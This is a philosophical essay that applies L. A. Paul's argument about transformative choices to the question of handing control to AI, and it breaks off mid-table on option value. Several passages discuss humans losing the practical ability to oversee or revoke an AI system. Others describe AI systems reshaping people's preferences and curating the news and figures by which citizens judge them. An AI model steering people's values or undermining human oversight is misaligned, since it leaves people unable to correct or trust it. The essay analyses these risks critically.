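# Ceding control to AI as a transformative choice, and whether it can be made rationally

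## The argument that transformative choices cannot be made rationally

A transformative choice is one where the chooser cannot know in advance what the result will be like to live through, and where the result will also change what she values. Having a first child is the usual example. Others are emigrating, joining the army, converting to a religion, or gaining a sense that one has lacked since birth. L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, gave the idea its present form in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, which argued that people cannot make such choices rationally in the way they ordinarily suppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* traces parts of the idea to earlier work by David Lewis on what experience teaches and by Edna Ullmann-Margalit on big decisions. Much of the literature in reply to Paul concerns parenthood, illness and faith, but her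 argument applies to any decision with these two features. One candidate is the decision, by a person or a whole society, to hand broad decision-making power to AI systems.

### Expected utility

Paul takes her picture of rational choice from decision theory. The chooser lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives every outcome a value (its utility) and a probability, multiplies the two and adds up the products. The sum is the option's expected utility:

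expected utility = (probability of outcome 1 × its utility) + (probability of outcome 2 × its utility) + …

She then picks the option with the highest sum. Suppose a diner must choose between a plain steak and an unusual seafood dish. A decent steak is worth 6 to her, and she is sure of getting one. Good seafood would be worth 10, and chewy, fishy seafood would be worth −5. She puts the chance of good seafood at 70 per cent. The steak scores 6 and the seafood scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5, so she should order the steak. In a better restaurant, where she puts the chance at 90 per cent, the seafood scores 8.5, so she should order the seafood.

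People don't calculate this exactly, and they don't need to. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, counts a choice as rational if the chooser can find approximate values for the outcomes that matter most and roughly follows the rule.

Economists often use the same formula only to summarise a person's preferences. In revealed preference theory, those preferences are rational if they satisfy certain axioms of consistency (someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, for instance), and utilities are not states of anyone's mind. Villiger (2024) explains in *Transformative Experience*, an overview of the debate, that Paul's problem hardly arises on this reading, because a decision to become a parent is rational so long as the parent's preferences satisfy these axioms. Paul instead treats expected utility as a guide to deliberation, in which the chooser decides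 by consulting values that are real features of her mind.

Some critics, including Isaacs and Khan, object that this is not the standard theory. They may well be right about the textbooks, but a couple deciding whether to have a child often have no settled preference to check for consistency, and they want help forming one. Paul (2012) had already said, in *Is our ordinary way of choosing to have children rational?*, that she was objecting to the ordinary conception of such decisions, and that decision theory could handle them if people changed how they decide.

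### The vampire and the parent

In *The Transformative Experience*, a talk to scientists, Paul (2014) asked her listeners to imagine that they had one chance to become a vampire. These vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals, which keeps morality out of the choice. All the listeners' friends and relatives have already become vampires and say that it is wonderful. When asked for more detail, the friends say that a human cannot understand and would have to become a vampire to know what it is like.

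Someone who accepted would learn what a vampire's life is like, which no description could have taught her. Paul calls this an epistemic transformation. She models it on the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned everything science can teach about colour. When Mary first sees something red, she still learns what it is like to see red. Small experiences can cause an epistemic transformation too. Nobody knows what durian, a pungent Southeast Asian fruit, tastes like before trying it, and people who have tried it disagree strongly about whether it is delicious or foul.

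Becoming a vampire, unlike tasting durian, would also be a personal transformation, meaning that the experience would change a person's core preferences or values. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that transform a person both epistemically and personally. On her account, once a person can imagine the new life from the inside, they discover things about it that alter what they want. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats it as an open question whether the learning has to come first or both changes can happen together.

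Dracula's offer is imaginary, but many people consider having a child, and Paul holds that their position is like Mary's. A person without children has never seen and touched her own newborn. The attachment she would feel depends partly on the particular child, who does not exist yet, and partly on hormonal changes, which both mothers and fathers undergo. She may feel elation, or she may feel despair, as many parents with postnatal depression do. Afterwards she may care less about her career, and more or less about her partner. She can't tell beforehand which of these will happen, because that depends on what having the child is like for her.

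### Four premises

Paul's argument, with its two kinds of transformation put together, runs as follows.

1. To choose rationally, a person needs at least approximate values for the outcomes of her options.
2. She can learn the subjective value of a new kind of experience, meaning the value to her of living through it, only by having the experience.
3. The experience may also change the values by which she would judge it.
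4. No rule of rationality settles which set of values should decide, her present one or her later one.

It follows that a person cannot decide rationally if she bases her choice on what the new life would be like. This applies equally to someone who has a child because she thinks she knows how parenthood would feel and to someone who stays childless for that reason.

The lack of a subjective value is worse than ordinary uncertainty. The diner could put 10 and −5 into her sum because she had eaten good and bad seafood before. A traveller choosing between pineapple and durian for breakfast can assign a value to the pineapple but not to the durian. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman suggested to Paul that one might divide the unknown outcome into "delicious" and "disgusting" and calculate with those. Paul answered that these words do not specify how intense the pleasure or disgust would be, and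 the sum depends on that. In the better restaurant, the seafood won by 8.5 to 6. If bad seafood were worth −50 to the diner instead of −5, the seafood would score 4 and lose, even though "disgusting" describes both cases. Guessing does not help either, because a chooser who happens to guess the right value still has no grounds for it.

Paul accepts that people can sometimes choose rationally while leaving subjective value out. A tourist who is offered a lot of money to taste Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, can rationally taste it for the money. A prospective parent might likewise go by the costs or her wish to pass on her genes, but Paul thinks the value of living through the outcome may be so high or so low that it outweighs everything else. She calls this likely, which is a little awkward because on her own view the chooser cannot estimate that value at all, but her argument requires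 only that it be possible.

The change of values is a separate difficulty, which would remain even if the chooser could foresee everything. In her talk, Paul described a person who loves her child-free life and does not want children, though all her evidence indicates that she would think parenthood far better once she had a child. Suppose that a child-free life is worth 8 and parenthood 2 by her present values, but 3 and 9 by the values she would have as a parent. Each set of values is consistent and gives a clear answer under the expected-utility rule, but the two answers are opposite, and the rule does not specify which set to use.

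Isaacs would say that standard decision theory uses only current preferences, so the child-free person should stay as she is. This settles her case by always favouring the self who is deciding. It is less help to a person who now just wants whichever life would be better to live, because to act on that wish she has to consider the values she would have in each life.

### Authenticity

A person might fill a gap in her own knowledge with statistics on how other people's lives turned out. Paul imagines Anne, who has always believed that a child would make her miserable but has one anyway because the statistics favour it. Something seems wrong with this choice, and Paul says that it lacks authenticity. A person chooses authentically when she acts on values that she can recognise as her own and understands the life and the self that she is choosing.

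Evidence that one will be content afterwards does not meet this demand. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, supposes that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy is happy afterwards, and that experts predict the same for the next patient. This is no reason to have the operation. When the experience itself produces the satisfaction, the satisfaction is not an independent check on whether the choice was right. Similarly, the contentment of vampires is evidence that vampires like being vampires, but not that a human should become one.

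Adding authenticity makes Paul's conclusion narrower than the claim that transformative choices are irrational, and harder to dismiss. According to Marcus Arvan's entry in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), Paul grants that a person with good statistical evidence can rationally choose a transformative experience. But she doubts that the person can also make that rational choice authentically if they decide by what the outcome would be like. People ordinarily expect their decisions to be both rational and authentic.

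How serious this loss is depends on how much authenticity is worth. Villiger notes that the literature still lacks a satisfactory definition of authenticity, and that the philosopher John Campbell thinks Paul ties it too closely to knowing what things are like. Paul presents the demand for authenticity as part of how people in affluent Western societies now think about their lives, and acknowledges that in the past many couples had children because they needed an heir or more help on the farm. Someone who does not share the modern ideal gives up less by following the figures. She still has to decide whether other people's later satisfaction, measured by their later values, is evidence of what she ought to want.

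### Can people know enough beforehand?

Many philosophers deny that the prospective parent is as ignorant as Mary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of their arguments. Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Krishnamurthy adds babysitting and raising a cat. Sharadin points to outward facts about parenthood, such as lost sleep and money, and argues that graduate students already know how these feel. A post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, *My thoughts on L. A. Paul’s “Transformative Experience”* (2025), makes a similar point about aunts, uncles and older siblings, and adds that people deciding on a second or third child have already been parents. Paul could accept the remark about later children, as her claim concerns the first. But she rejects the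 comparison with babysitting. She says it teaches a person how to hold a baby and change a nappy, but caring for one's own child is different in kind, if only because babysitters don't go through the biological changes.

Other critics argue that people can imagine much of what a transformative experience would be like. Amy Kind holds that new experiences differ from familiar ones only in degree, so a person who can imagine babysitting for the first time could, with enough skill, build on that to imagine parenthood. Nomy Arpaly attributes most of the difficulty to poor imagination. Few people have considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach, though in principle they could have worked it out. She thinks the surprises of a new life are often like this. Paul thinks no novel or film can get anyone over what she calls the epistemic wall.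 She challenges doubters to tell a Vietnam veteran that they know what the war was like because they have seen a graphic film about it.

The veteran would be right to object, but the example proves less than Paul needs. Her first premise requires only approximate values, and someone who has watched the film has decent grounds for assigning combat a low value. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics calls this a "silver standard": a person may know too little to grasp the whole of an experience and still know enough to choose. Some outcomes barely need imagining, and Campbell and Mosquera, whose work Villiger cites, give the example of shark attacks, which people can authentically turn down without having experienced one. Villiger also reports a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people forecast their feelings no worse for transformative outcomes than for familiar ones.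 This is evidence against a special problem with new experiences, though it is equally compatible with people being rather bad at forecasting their feelings in both cases.

Paul answered Harman differently. If Harman's earlier experiences were similar enough, then she did know what becoming a parent would be like, and it was not a transformative experience for her because the transformation had happened earlier. A person who already knows enough about what an experience would be like does not face a transformative choice, so the same event may be transformative for one person and not for another.

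This reply is consistent, but it means that neither parenthood nor any other named event is guaranteed to fall under the argument. Whether it does depends on each chooser's past experience, and Villiger lists the point at which an experience becomes transformative as an unsolved problem. The argument is strongest when the chooser has had no similar experience, as when a person deaf from birth considers a cochlear implant. It is much weaker for a woman considering motherhood who has already brought up three younger brothers.

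Even she still has a problem, because knowing what sleepless nights are like does not help her choose between the values she has now and those she would have as a mother. Rachael Briggs has argued that changing preferences are a problem for decision theory with or without a new kind of experience. This part of the problem is therefore less specific to Paul's argument, and a better imagination will not remove it.

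### Other grounds for choosing

The remaining replies look for some other basis on which a person could choose.

- Paul's own proposal is that a person can choose for the sake of revelation, the discovery of what the new life and the new self are like.
- Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, call Paul's original argument fallacious and hold that the reports of people who have had an experience can show how good it is, even if they cannot convey what it is like.
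- A person can consult her higher-order preferences, that is, her preferences about which preferences to have or to act on.
- Richard Pettigrew would combine the utilities of her past, present and future selves in a single weighted sum.
- Antti Kauppinen and others would set aside how the experience feels and decide on what is objectively valuable, including its effects on other people and the moral reasons for and against.
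- For Ruth Chang a commitment can itself supply the missing reason, for Agnes Callard a person can aspire to values she only half grasps, and for Ullmann-Margalit some of these choices lie beyond reasons altogether.
- Someone who can say little about values or probabilities might still follow a rule of caution and avoid the option with the worst possible outcome.

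## Whether ceding control to AI is a transformative choice

Most ways of handing decisions to AI systems do not transform anyone. Someone who asks a chatbot which savings account pays more interest will still want the same things afterwards. Whether Paul's argument applies to AI depends on how much control a person or society hands over and whether they can take it back.

### Four degrees of delegation

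| Degree | A person | A society |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for advice | A patient asks an AI system about a treatment and then decides with her doctor. | A finance ministry asks for a forecast and writes its own budget. |
| Delegating one task | An investor lets a system manage her pension fund. | A city lets a system time its traffic lights. |
| Broad delegation | A system runs her money, her medical care and her working week, and she can dismiss it. | AI systems set budgets, decide most court cases and direct defence, and parliament can end the arrangement. |
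| Ceding control | She has the same arrangement but can no longer end it in practice. | The arrangement is the same, but no human institution can end it in practice. |

Whether someone is taking advice from an AI or delegating to it depends on what she does with its output. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use "delegation" for cases where someone adopts an AI's recommendation in an important decision with little checking, comparison or thought of her own. A patient who simply follows a chatbot's recommendation has therefore delegated, even if she thinks she only asked for advice. They add that nobody yet knows how common this is, because most studies record what people intend or report rather than what they do.

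Institutions can also cede control without noticing. Boyd's *Offloading Ourselves*, the founding document of an AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute, discusses Maven, an AI targeting system that the American military uses. A human still chooses whether to fire each missile, but news reports suggest that the operator has far too little time to verify the information behind the choice. Boyd concludes that the operator is little more than a button-pusher, though a defence ministry could sincerely describe Maven's role as advice.

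Broad delegation differs from ceding control because the delegator can still take decisions back. Democracies delegate many decisions to unelected central banks, constitutional courts and regulatory agencies. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this works because legislatures and voters can monitor these bodies, judge their performance and revoke their powers. A government that could no longer do this with an AI system would have ceded control, even if it kept the legal right to switch the system off.

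### The citizen's choice

Suppose a government wants an AI system to set public budgets, decide court cases and command the country's defence. The system would also invest people's savings, pay their bills and choose their medical treatment. The government asks a citizen to back the plan, which has two versions. One is permanent. The other is a five-year trial, after which people take the decisions back unless they renew it.

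A trial of AI control counts as broad delegation if people really could end it, while making the arrangement permanent means ceding control. Supporters of ceding control promise better medicine, fairer courts and higher incomes. Even if we assume for now that the system would deliver these, a citizen still has to ask whether she can know what living under it would be like, and whether it would change what she wants.

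### What it would be like not to decide

The citizen has made her own important decisions throughout her adult life, and nobody else has lived under this arrangement either. She might feel relieved to have no bills to worry about and no treatment to choose, or she might feel useless, or that her life is no longer her own. On Paul's account, she cannot learn which she would feel by reading about it.

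However, much of the outcome is familiar. The citizen knows what it is like to be healthy, to have enough money and to feel safe walking home, and she can roughly value having more of each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Zimmerman and Ullman on how people judge unfamiliar things by the nearest familiar ones. Someone who has eaten red and green grapes has good reason to expect that a yellow one will not be wildly different. If a pension fund already invests the citizen's savings and a doctor already chooses most of her medicines, she might similarly be able to predict what it would be like for an AI system to make such decisions.

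Many people live under decisions they do not make, including soldiers, prisoners, monks and the subjects of dictatorships, so being under someone else's direction is not a new kind of experience. But it may still be new to this citizen, and a soldier's familiarity with taking orders does not help her. Childhood is a better precedent because everyone has had one. However, children expect to take over the decisions as they grow up, and the permanent version of the plan would remove that expectation.

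Ceding control to AI also differs from the ways people already delegate decisions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that someone who relies on a doctor or a lawyer hands over only part of the decision and can contest the advice, and that the professional is accountable for it. They warn that delegation to AI may become total and largely impossible to contest, with nobody liable for mistakes. The citizen can now get a second opinion on a treatment and sue if it goes badly, but under the plan, the system that chose the treatment might also give the second opinion and hear the lawsuit. She can therefore learn little from her experience of doctors and pension funds about what it would be like to have no one independent to appeal to.

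So the plan is only partly unfamiliar. The citizen can roughly estimate how much she would value the material results, but perhaps not how much she would value a life in which she makes no important decisions. Paul's argument works only if the unfamiliar part might matter enough to outweigh the rest. This is easy to believe of a judge, or of a disabled woman who fought for years to direct her own care, but harder to believe of someone who rarely votes and has never opened a pension statement.

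### Skills, ambitions and values

The plan might also change the citizen herself. Boyd's council starts from the old idea that people become what they repeatedly do. In one example, a teacher lets ChatGPT write his lecture. The lecture may be perfectly good, but he has lost the hours of preparation that were also shaping him as a teacher. Likewise, a citizen who stops budgeting, choosing treatments and arguing about taxes will probably get worse at all of them. Boyd allows that AI could work like an electric bicycle, which can take its rider further or let him coast. The comparison suits taking AI's advice better than ceding control to it, because the rider still steers.

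Losing a skill such as long division, however, is not in itself a personal transformation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports studies in which Molouki and colleagues asked which changes people regard as altering who they are. Changes in morality and personality seemed the most drastic, along with the loss of traits that people think shape how they live. By this standard, a citizen who forgot how to fill in a tax return would be much the same person. She might not be if she stopped feeling responsible for how her country treats its prisoners, and nor might a lawyer who had to give up her lifelong aim of becoming a judge.

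Whether such changes would happen is mostly a guess. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno find almost no systematic research on how repeated delegation to AI affects people's ability to deliberate for themselves. The change might be welcome, since a citizen with no forms to fill in could become a more attentive friend. Paul's third premise requires only that a person's values might change, so this guess is enough to satisfy it, but almost any long experience would also satisfy it, including moving to a new town. There is a stronger case for calling the permanent plan transformative than there is for most such experiences, because the plan would remove for life many of the activities in which people find out what they care about.

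On this evidence, asking for advice or delegating a single task is very rarely transformative. The five-year trial could be transformative for some people, and the permanent version probably would be for many.

### How it differs from having a child

The plan differs from parenthood in how many other people it would affect. A woman who has a child creates a new person and changes her partner's life, but her neighbours go on much as before. Under the plan, the citizen's neighbours would come under the same courts and military command as she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Farbod Akhlaghi's view that people have a moral duty not to interfere when others choose transformative experiences to discover who they will become. This duty protects the citizen's choice to hand over her own finances, but it counts against her helping to hand over everyone's courts, because that would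 transform people who had made no such choice.

This would affect children most. Parents considering a cochlear implant for a deaf child ideally decide before the child is three, and a child who grows up hearing cannot say what growing up deaf would have been like. Children born under the permanent plan to cede control to AI would be in a similar position. They would never have made an important decision, so they could not compare their lives with the ones they might have had.

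Having a child is also irreversible, but parents regain some of their freedom as the child grows up, and other people remain childless, so both ways of life continue. A permanent handover might leave no one living the old way. Rost argues that a legal power to override a governing AI is not enough, because people must also be able to use that power without needing abilities greater than their own. He finds that under a hypothetical authority far more intelligent than humans, safeguards that normally work independently would weaken together, because they all depend on people's capacity to oversee it. The citizen's plan has a cruder version of this problem because it puts budgets, courts and defence, which ordinarily restrain one another, under a single system. People would have a better chance of taking control back from a less capable system.

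A five-year trial would preserve the chance to restore the old institutions, but ending it would not return citizens to where they started. Paul observes that a choice can seem reversible when its effect on the person is not. Parliament could take back the budget in year six, but citizens would have spent five years without deciding much, and judges would be out of practice. A trial could still be reasonable, just as going to university can be, even though its effects can't be undone either. There is also a risk that control would be lost gradually through a series of renewals.

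Both a baby and an AI system can change a person's values, but only the AI system could also select the news the citizen reads and compile the figures by which she judges its control. It could influence her even if nobody designed it to persuade her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a paper on what AI systems should aim at, warns that a system which optimises for a person's current preferences risks shifting them in undesirable ways. For instance, if a care system counts as successful whenever the citizen is satisfied, it can succeed either by improving her care or by lowering her expectations. Conversely, according to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), a system that anchors people to their present values may keep them from the experiences through which they would have grown.

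This influence can begin before anyone compares options. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, points out that when an AI system turns need into a predicted cost, or merit into a score, it helps determine which futures seem realistic. A citizen looking back on the trial might then judge it by standards that came from the AI system being tested. How much AI changes people's views is an empirical question, but parents do not have this particular reason to distrust their later approval.

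### Refusing may transform her too

Someone who decides against having a child mostly keeps the life she already knows, though, as Paul says, she does not know what she is missing. The citizen may not have that option, because if other people, firms and countries hand their decisions to AI, her job and her country's defences may change whether or not she backs the plan.

Ji describes a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable. Within a few years, AI has automated simpler programming tasks and competition for junior jobs has intensified. The student did not choose this change and could not have escaped it by refusing to use AI. Mark Zuckerberg, whom Boyd quotes, expects people without AI glasses or something similar to be at a significant cognitive disadvantage to their colleagues and competitors. Zuckerberg sells the glasses, which is a reason to give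 his forecast less weight. The pressure to use AI is easier to see in war. Maven and Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly let American and Israeli forces select targets much faster than before, and an army that insists on slow human judgement may have to fight one that has given it up.

Ji borrows Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting and drifting. A person opts when she faces a life-changing choice as her own, and drifts when she ends up in a new life through inertia or circumstance. A citizen who refuses a plan to cede control to AI could still drift into many of the changes she rejected.

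A child-free person can at least estimate the value of staying as she is. If both ceding control and refusing lead to unfamiliar lives, the citizen may be unable to estimate the value of either, and "keep what you know" is no longer good advice because neither option preserves the life she knows. This removes one reason to refuse but doesn't give her a reason to accept. The options still differ in that a citizen who refuses this year can usually accept later, but one who accepts the permanent plan can't reverse her choice. How much refusal would transform her also depends on how many others refuse.

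### When the chooser is a group

Paul's argument is about a person, who experiences outcomes from a single point of view. A society may not have such a point of view. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, defines an agent functionally, as something that represents how the world is, has goals for how it should be, and can act on both. A well-organised firm, court or state can be an agent in this sense, but the shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket are not. List tentatively argues that group agents have no conscious experience. His argument rests on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that he acknowledges is controversial. Others disagree with his conclusion. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Kramer, in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, defends the possibility of group consciousness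 against List.

If List is right, a state cannot undergo an epistemic transformation, because there is no experience for it to learn about, so Paul's second premise does not apply to it. The state could still be ignorant in more ordinary ways. John Quiggin's research project at the University of Queensland starts from the observation that policymakers, like individuals, must act without being aware of every relevant possibility. The state's goals could also change, even if it has no experiences. A country that puts liberty before security might, after ten years under the AI system, put security first, and it would again be unclear which ranking should govern the original choice.

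The citizens do have experiences, but these would differ. The plan might relieve an exhausted carer, humiliate a retired judge and go almost unnoticed by their neighbour. The choice therefore involves millions of unknown values, where a prospective parent's involves one. Even if all of them were known, the expected-utility rule would not specify how much each person's should count. List also distinguishes group agents from people who merely act together, such as several people carrying a piano downstairs. A society could cede control through many separate acts of this second kind, without anyone facing the whole choice.

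A society's later values may also belong to different people. After sixty years of the permanent plan, most people living under it would have been born after the decision or been too young to take part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar process in elite universities, which Jennifer Morton has studied. Students may arrive with no wish to protect the elite, leave as members of it, and then shape policy for those who come after them. An AI system that helped shape each new generation could reinforce itself in the same way.

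Finally, a plan that would benefit each person separately can be bad for everyone together. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite Kleinberg and Raghavan's work on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Overall welfare may fall even if the algorithm makes each decision-maker, considered alone, more accurate. Even if the citizen is right that the system would invest her savings better than she does, her country could be worse off if the system invested everyone's savings.

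## Choosing in order to discover what life would be like

The citizen who must vote on the AI plan cannot estimate what a life without important decisions would be like. Paul thinks a person in this position can still choose rationally if she asks whether she wants to find out what the new life is like, rather than how good it would be. Paul calls this discovery revelation and holds that people can value it for its own sake.

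### Paul's proposal

A human who considers Dracula's offer using the ordinary expected-utility rule must assign a utility to living as a vampire, and she cannot. Paul replaces that outcome with discovering what it is like to live as a vampire. The chooser can assign a value to this outcome now because she has made discoveries before and knows whether she wants more of them. The rest of the rule stays the same.

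*Choosing to be changed* (McQueen, 2017) gives the example of Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is thinking of working in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. Julia doesn't know what the work would be like or how it would change her. But she does know whether she values new experiences and wants to discover how they change her. If she does, then according to Paul's proposal, it is rational for her to go, however the experience turns out.

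Even if Julia is curious about the hospital, she must still decide whether to follow her present values or her later ones. Paul therefore adds that Julia should ask whether she wants to discover who she would become, including what that person would prefer. *Transformative Experiences and How to Live Life to the Fullest* (Ulusoy, 2018), a master's thesis about revelation, describes this as a higher-order preference to change one's current preferences. Julia can consult this higher-order preference before she leaves, but going to Syria may also change her desire for discovery.

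People can refuse on the same basis. A woman can turn down parenthood without claiming to know that she would dislike it. According to Paul, she can choose to keep her current life and self, at least for now, and she is not being obtuse if parents turn out to be happier than she is. Likewise, a citizen could accept every forecast that she would be content under the AI plan and still vote against it because she prefers to remain who she is.

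The proposal's main attraction is that someone who chooses revelation acts on a wish of her own and understands that she cannot foresee the result, whereas Anne had a child because of other people's statistics. Paul adds that others can hold such a person responsible for her choice without praising or blaming her for an outcome she could not have foreseen. This is easier to accept for a new parent than for a government that has handed its courts over to AI.

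McQueen distinguishes two versions of the proposal. On the strong version, revelation is the only rational basis for a transformative choice. On the weak version, revelation is the only basis for someone who wants to decide by what the experience would be like, and she can weigh it alongside her other reasons. Paul accepts the weak version. She says that moral values should also help determine who people become but often leave the choice open. The strong version is easy to refute, since a queen can rationally have a child to give her country an heir. The weak version is therefore the one worth testing.

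### Knowing what a discovery is worth

The philosopher Krister Bykvist doubts that the chooser knows the value of the discovery any better than she knows the value of the life. In *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences* (2019), he asks what makes a revelation valuable. If it is how the revelation feels, Julia has to know how this particular one would feel to know its value. Bykvist has both tasted Vegemite and become a parent, and he reports that discovering what one was like felt quite different from discovering what the other was like. Julia's past discoveries may therefore be a poor guide to the value of her next one.

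Paul could reply that discoveries have enough in common for Julia to extrapolate from those she has already made. But then a prospective parent could also extrapolate from sleepless nights and people she has loved, and she would not need to base her choice on revelation.

Bykvist thinks that leaving out the feeling of discovery removes the difficulty. Someone who is curious about durian wants to know how it tastes and doesn't care how it feels to know. She can tell that she has this wish before tasting it. On this reading, Paul is right that a preference for discovery is available beforehand, but the chooser weighs it against her health, money and duties like any other preference. Bykvist concludes that the chooser doesn't need to recast the decision.

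Paul's proposal also solves only part of the original problem. Someone deciding whether to try durian may only want to know how it tastes, so her curiosity can settle the choice. The citizen presumably also cares how well the rest of her life goes. She can count the value of satisfying her curiosity, but she still can't assign a value to living under the plan. The proposal lets her choose rationally only if she is willing to leave that value out, and leaving it out would be stranger the longer and more serious the experience is.

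### Duties to other people

Bykvist accepts revelation as a reason for tasting a new fruit when it is safe and nothing else is at stake. He thinks that people who said they became parents or went to war to find out how it felt would usually sound frivolous and self-absorbed. McQueen imagines an expectant mother who says she became pregnant to discover what being a parent would be like. We would expect her to mention love for the child, her ability to care for it or her partner's wishes. A husband who asked why his spouse married him would also be unhappy to hear that it was to discover what marriage would be like.

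The objection is clearest when the experience belongs mainly to someone else. *Choosing to be changed* discusses the philosopher Shupe, who considers parents deciding whether their deaf child should have a cochlear implant. What the implant will be like for the child matters most, so the parents' own interest in discovery is irrelevant. Shupe thinks most of Paul's other cases avoid this objection because they mainly affect the person choosing. McQueen disagrees, because people who emigrate or change careers also change the lives of their partners and children.

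The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this objection may not count against revelation in particular, because it is a moral objection and would apply equally to a person who had a child purely out of self-interest. This defence seems right, because a choice can be rational and still be wrong. But accepting it also means conceding that a wish to discover what life would be like cannot override what the chooser owes to others.

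McQueen thinks people should look first to their practical identity, meaning the values, roles and commitments they endorse. Julia can go to Syria because she is a doctor who wants to help people in need, whatever the work is like. Curiosity can still decide some cases. McQueen describes a woman who has no patriotic or family reason to become a soldier but strongly wants to know what a real battle is like, so revelation is her only basis for choosing. Curiosity can also break a tie for someone who values both family life and solitary travel, and whose commitments equally support having a child and staying childless.

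A citizen who lets an AI system run her own money and working week could therefore give curiosity as her reason, provided that her family would not suffer if it went badly. She could not give that reason for handing over everybody's courts. If the system sentenced her neighbour to ten years in prison and he asked why a machine had decided his case, he could not be expected to accept the answer "We wanted to see what it would be like." Akhlaghi claims a right to discover who one will become, but only in one's own life. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* disputes even that right, objecting that Akhlaghi calls it highly plausible but offers little further argument for it.

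A vote would not remove the difficulty. Majorities also tax people who voted against them, but the minority uses the roads and hospitals that those taxes fund. If 60 per cent of citizens backed the plan out of curiosity, satisfying that curiosity would give the other 40 per cent only a discovery they did not want.

### Two unfamiliar lives

Valuing revelation guides a choice most clearly when one option is new and the other is the chooser's current life. If she wants to discover, she takes the new option, and otherwise she stays as she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from the philosopher Agnes Callard that someone who values revelation for its own sake has no way to value one revelation above another. A school-leaver torn between joining the army and entering a convent would discover a new life and a new self either way. Ulusoy likewise concludes that a taste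 for discovery alone is no basis for choosing between transformative experiences.

Paul acknowledges that people sometimes face two transformative options, and says they must then choose which kind of life to discover. This describes the choice correctly but gives no method for making it. A better reply is that people are usually curious about something in particular. Someone can want to know what prayer and silence would do to her much more than what drill and combat would do, and she can consult that preference before she has tried either.

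However, the school-leaver is more curious about one life than the other only because she knows something about convents and armies. Ulusoy allows that outside information, such as other people's reports, might help a chooser judge what a discovery is worth to her, but finds that this does not solve the problem of changing preferences. The school-leaver may be more curious about the convent and still not know whether to trust her current values or those she would have as a nun. If she uses reports to judge which life is more worth discovering, she might reasonably also use them to judge which life would be better.

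The objection matters for the AI plan because refusing may transform the citizen too, if other countries go ahead without hers. Suppose she values discovery at 4, whatever she discovers. She would then add 4 to the value of both accepting and refusing, so the difference between them would stay the same. Curiosity can change her decision only if she is more curious about one future than the other. Some people would surely want to see what an AI-run country is like, but others might be just as interested in how people would govern themselves when few others still did.

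### Terrible discoveries

A person who values revelation for its own sake seems to have some reason to undergo anything new, however bad. Solitary confinement would teach most people something about themselves that they could not have learned otherwise. Rushton's blog post *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes a passage from Paul's book saying that even choices which bring hardship are "not without revelation". Paul means this as consolation, since a person can live authentically with a choice that went wrong. But it implies that a disastrous choice can give the chooser the revelation they wanted, just as a happy one can.

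This is less of a problem for the weak version of the proposal, which gives the discovery only some limited value. Someone who has never been in solitary confinement can still know that it causes severe suffering and decide that the suffering outweighs the value of discovering what it is like. Paul asks which possible selves are too dangerous even to consider, so she evidently does not think that every discovery is worth making.

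The reply works only when the chooser can recognise the terrible option beforehand. Bykvist places Paul's cases within decision theorists' research on "awareness of unawareness", which means knowing that a choice may have important consequences one cannot yet grasp. Paul's example of such ignorance is the possible creation of an AI that could surpass anything a human can do. Handing decisions to such a system might go very well or very badly, and the citizen would discover something new either way. Her curiosity therefore gives her a reason to accept the plan, but it does not protect her if the plan goes badly.

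### Why a trial is usually better

Being able to stop gives some protection. In Paul's account of small experiences, people can try a new food just to see what it is like, because they can move on if they dislike it. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until one has learned more. Suppose a government is considering flooding a valley to make a reservoir, but does not know how much water its towns will need. If it waits a year to find out, it can still build the reservoir if the need is large or keep the valley if the need is small. Waiting has drawbacks, but the government can use what it learns only if it has not already flooded the valley.

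A trial of AI control also has option value, and unlike waiting, it lets people discover what the arrangement is like. Suppose that handing over decisions has a 0.4 probability of turning out well, which is worth 10, and a 0.6 probability of turning out badly, which is worth −10. Refusing is worth 0. These numbers are invented and leave out the possibility that refusal also transforms people. Under the permanent plan, citizens have to live with a bad result. Running a trial subtracts 1 whatever the result, but citizens can return to the old arrangement, worth 0, if the result is bad and carry on if it is good. The last column adds a value *r* for discovery, which both versions of the plan would bring.

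| Option | Turns out well (0.4) | Turns out badly (0.6) | Expected utility | With discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent plan | 10 | −10 | −2 | *r* − 2 |
| Trial | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 3 | *r* + 3 |

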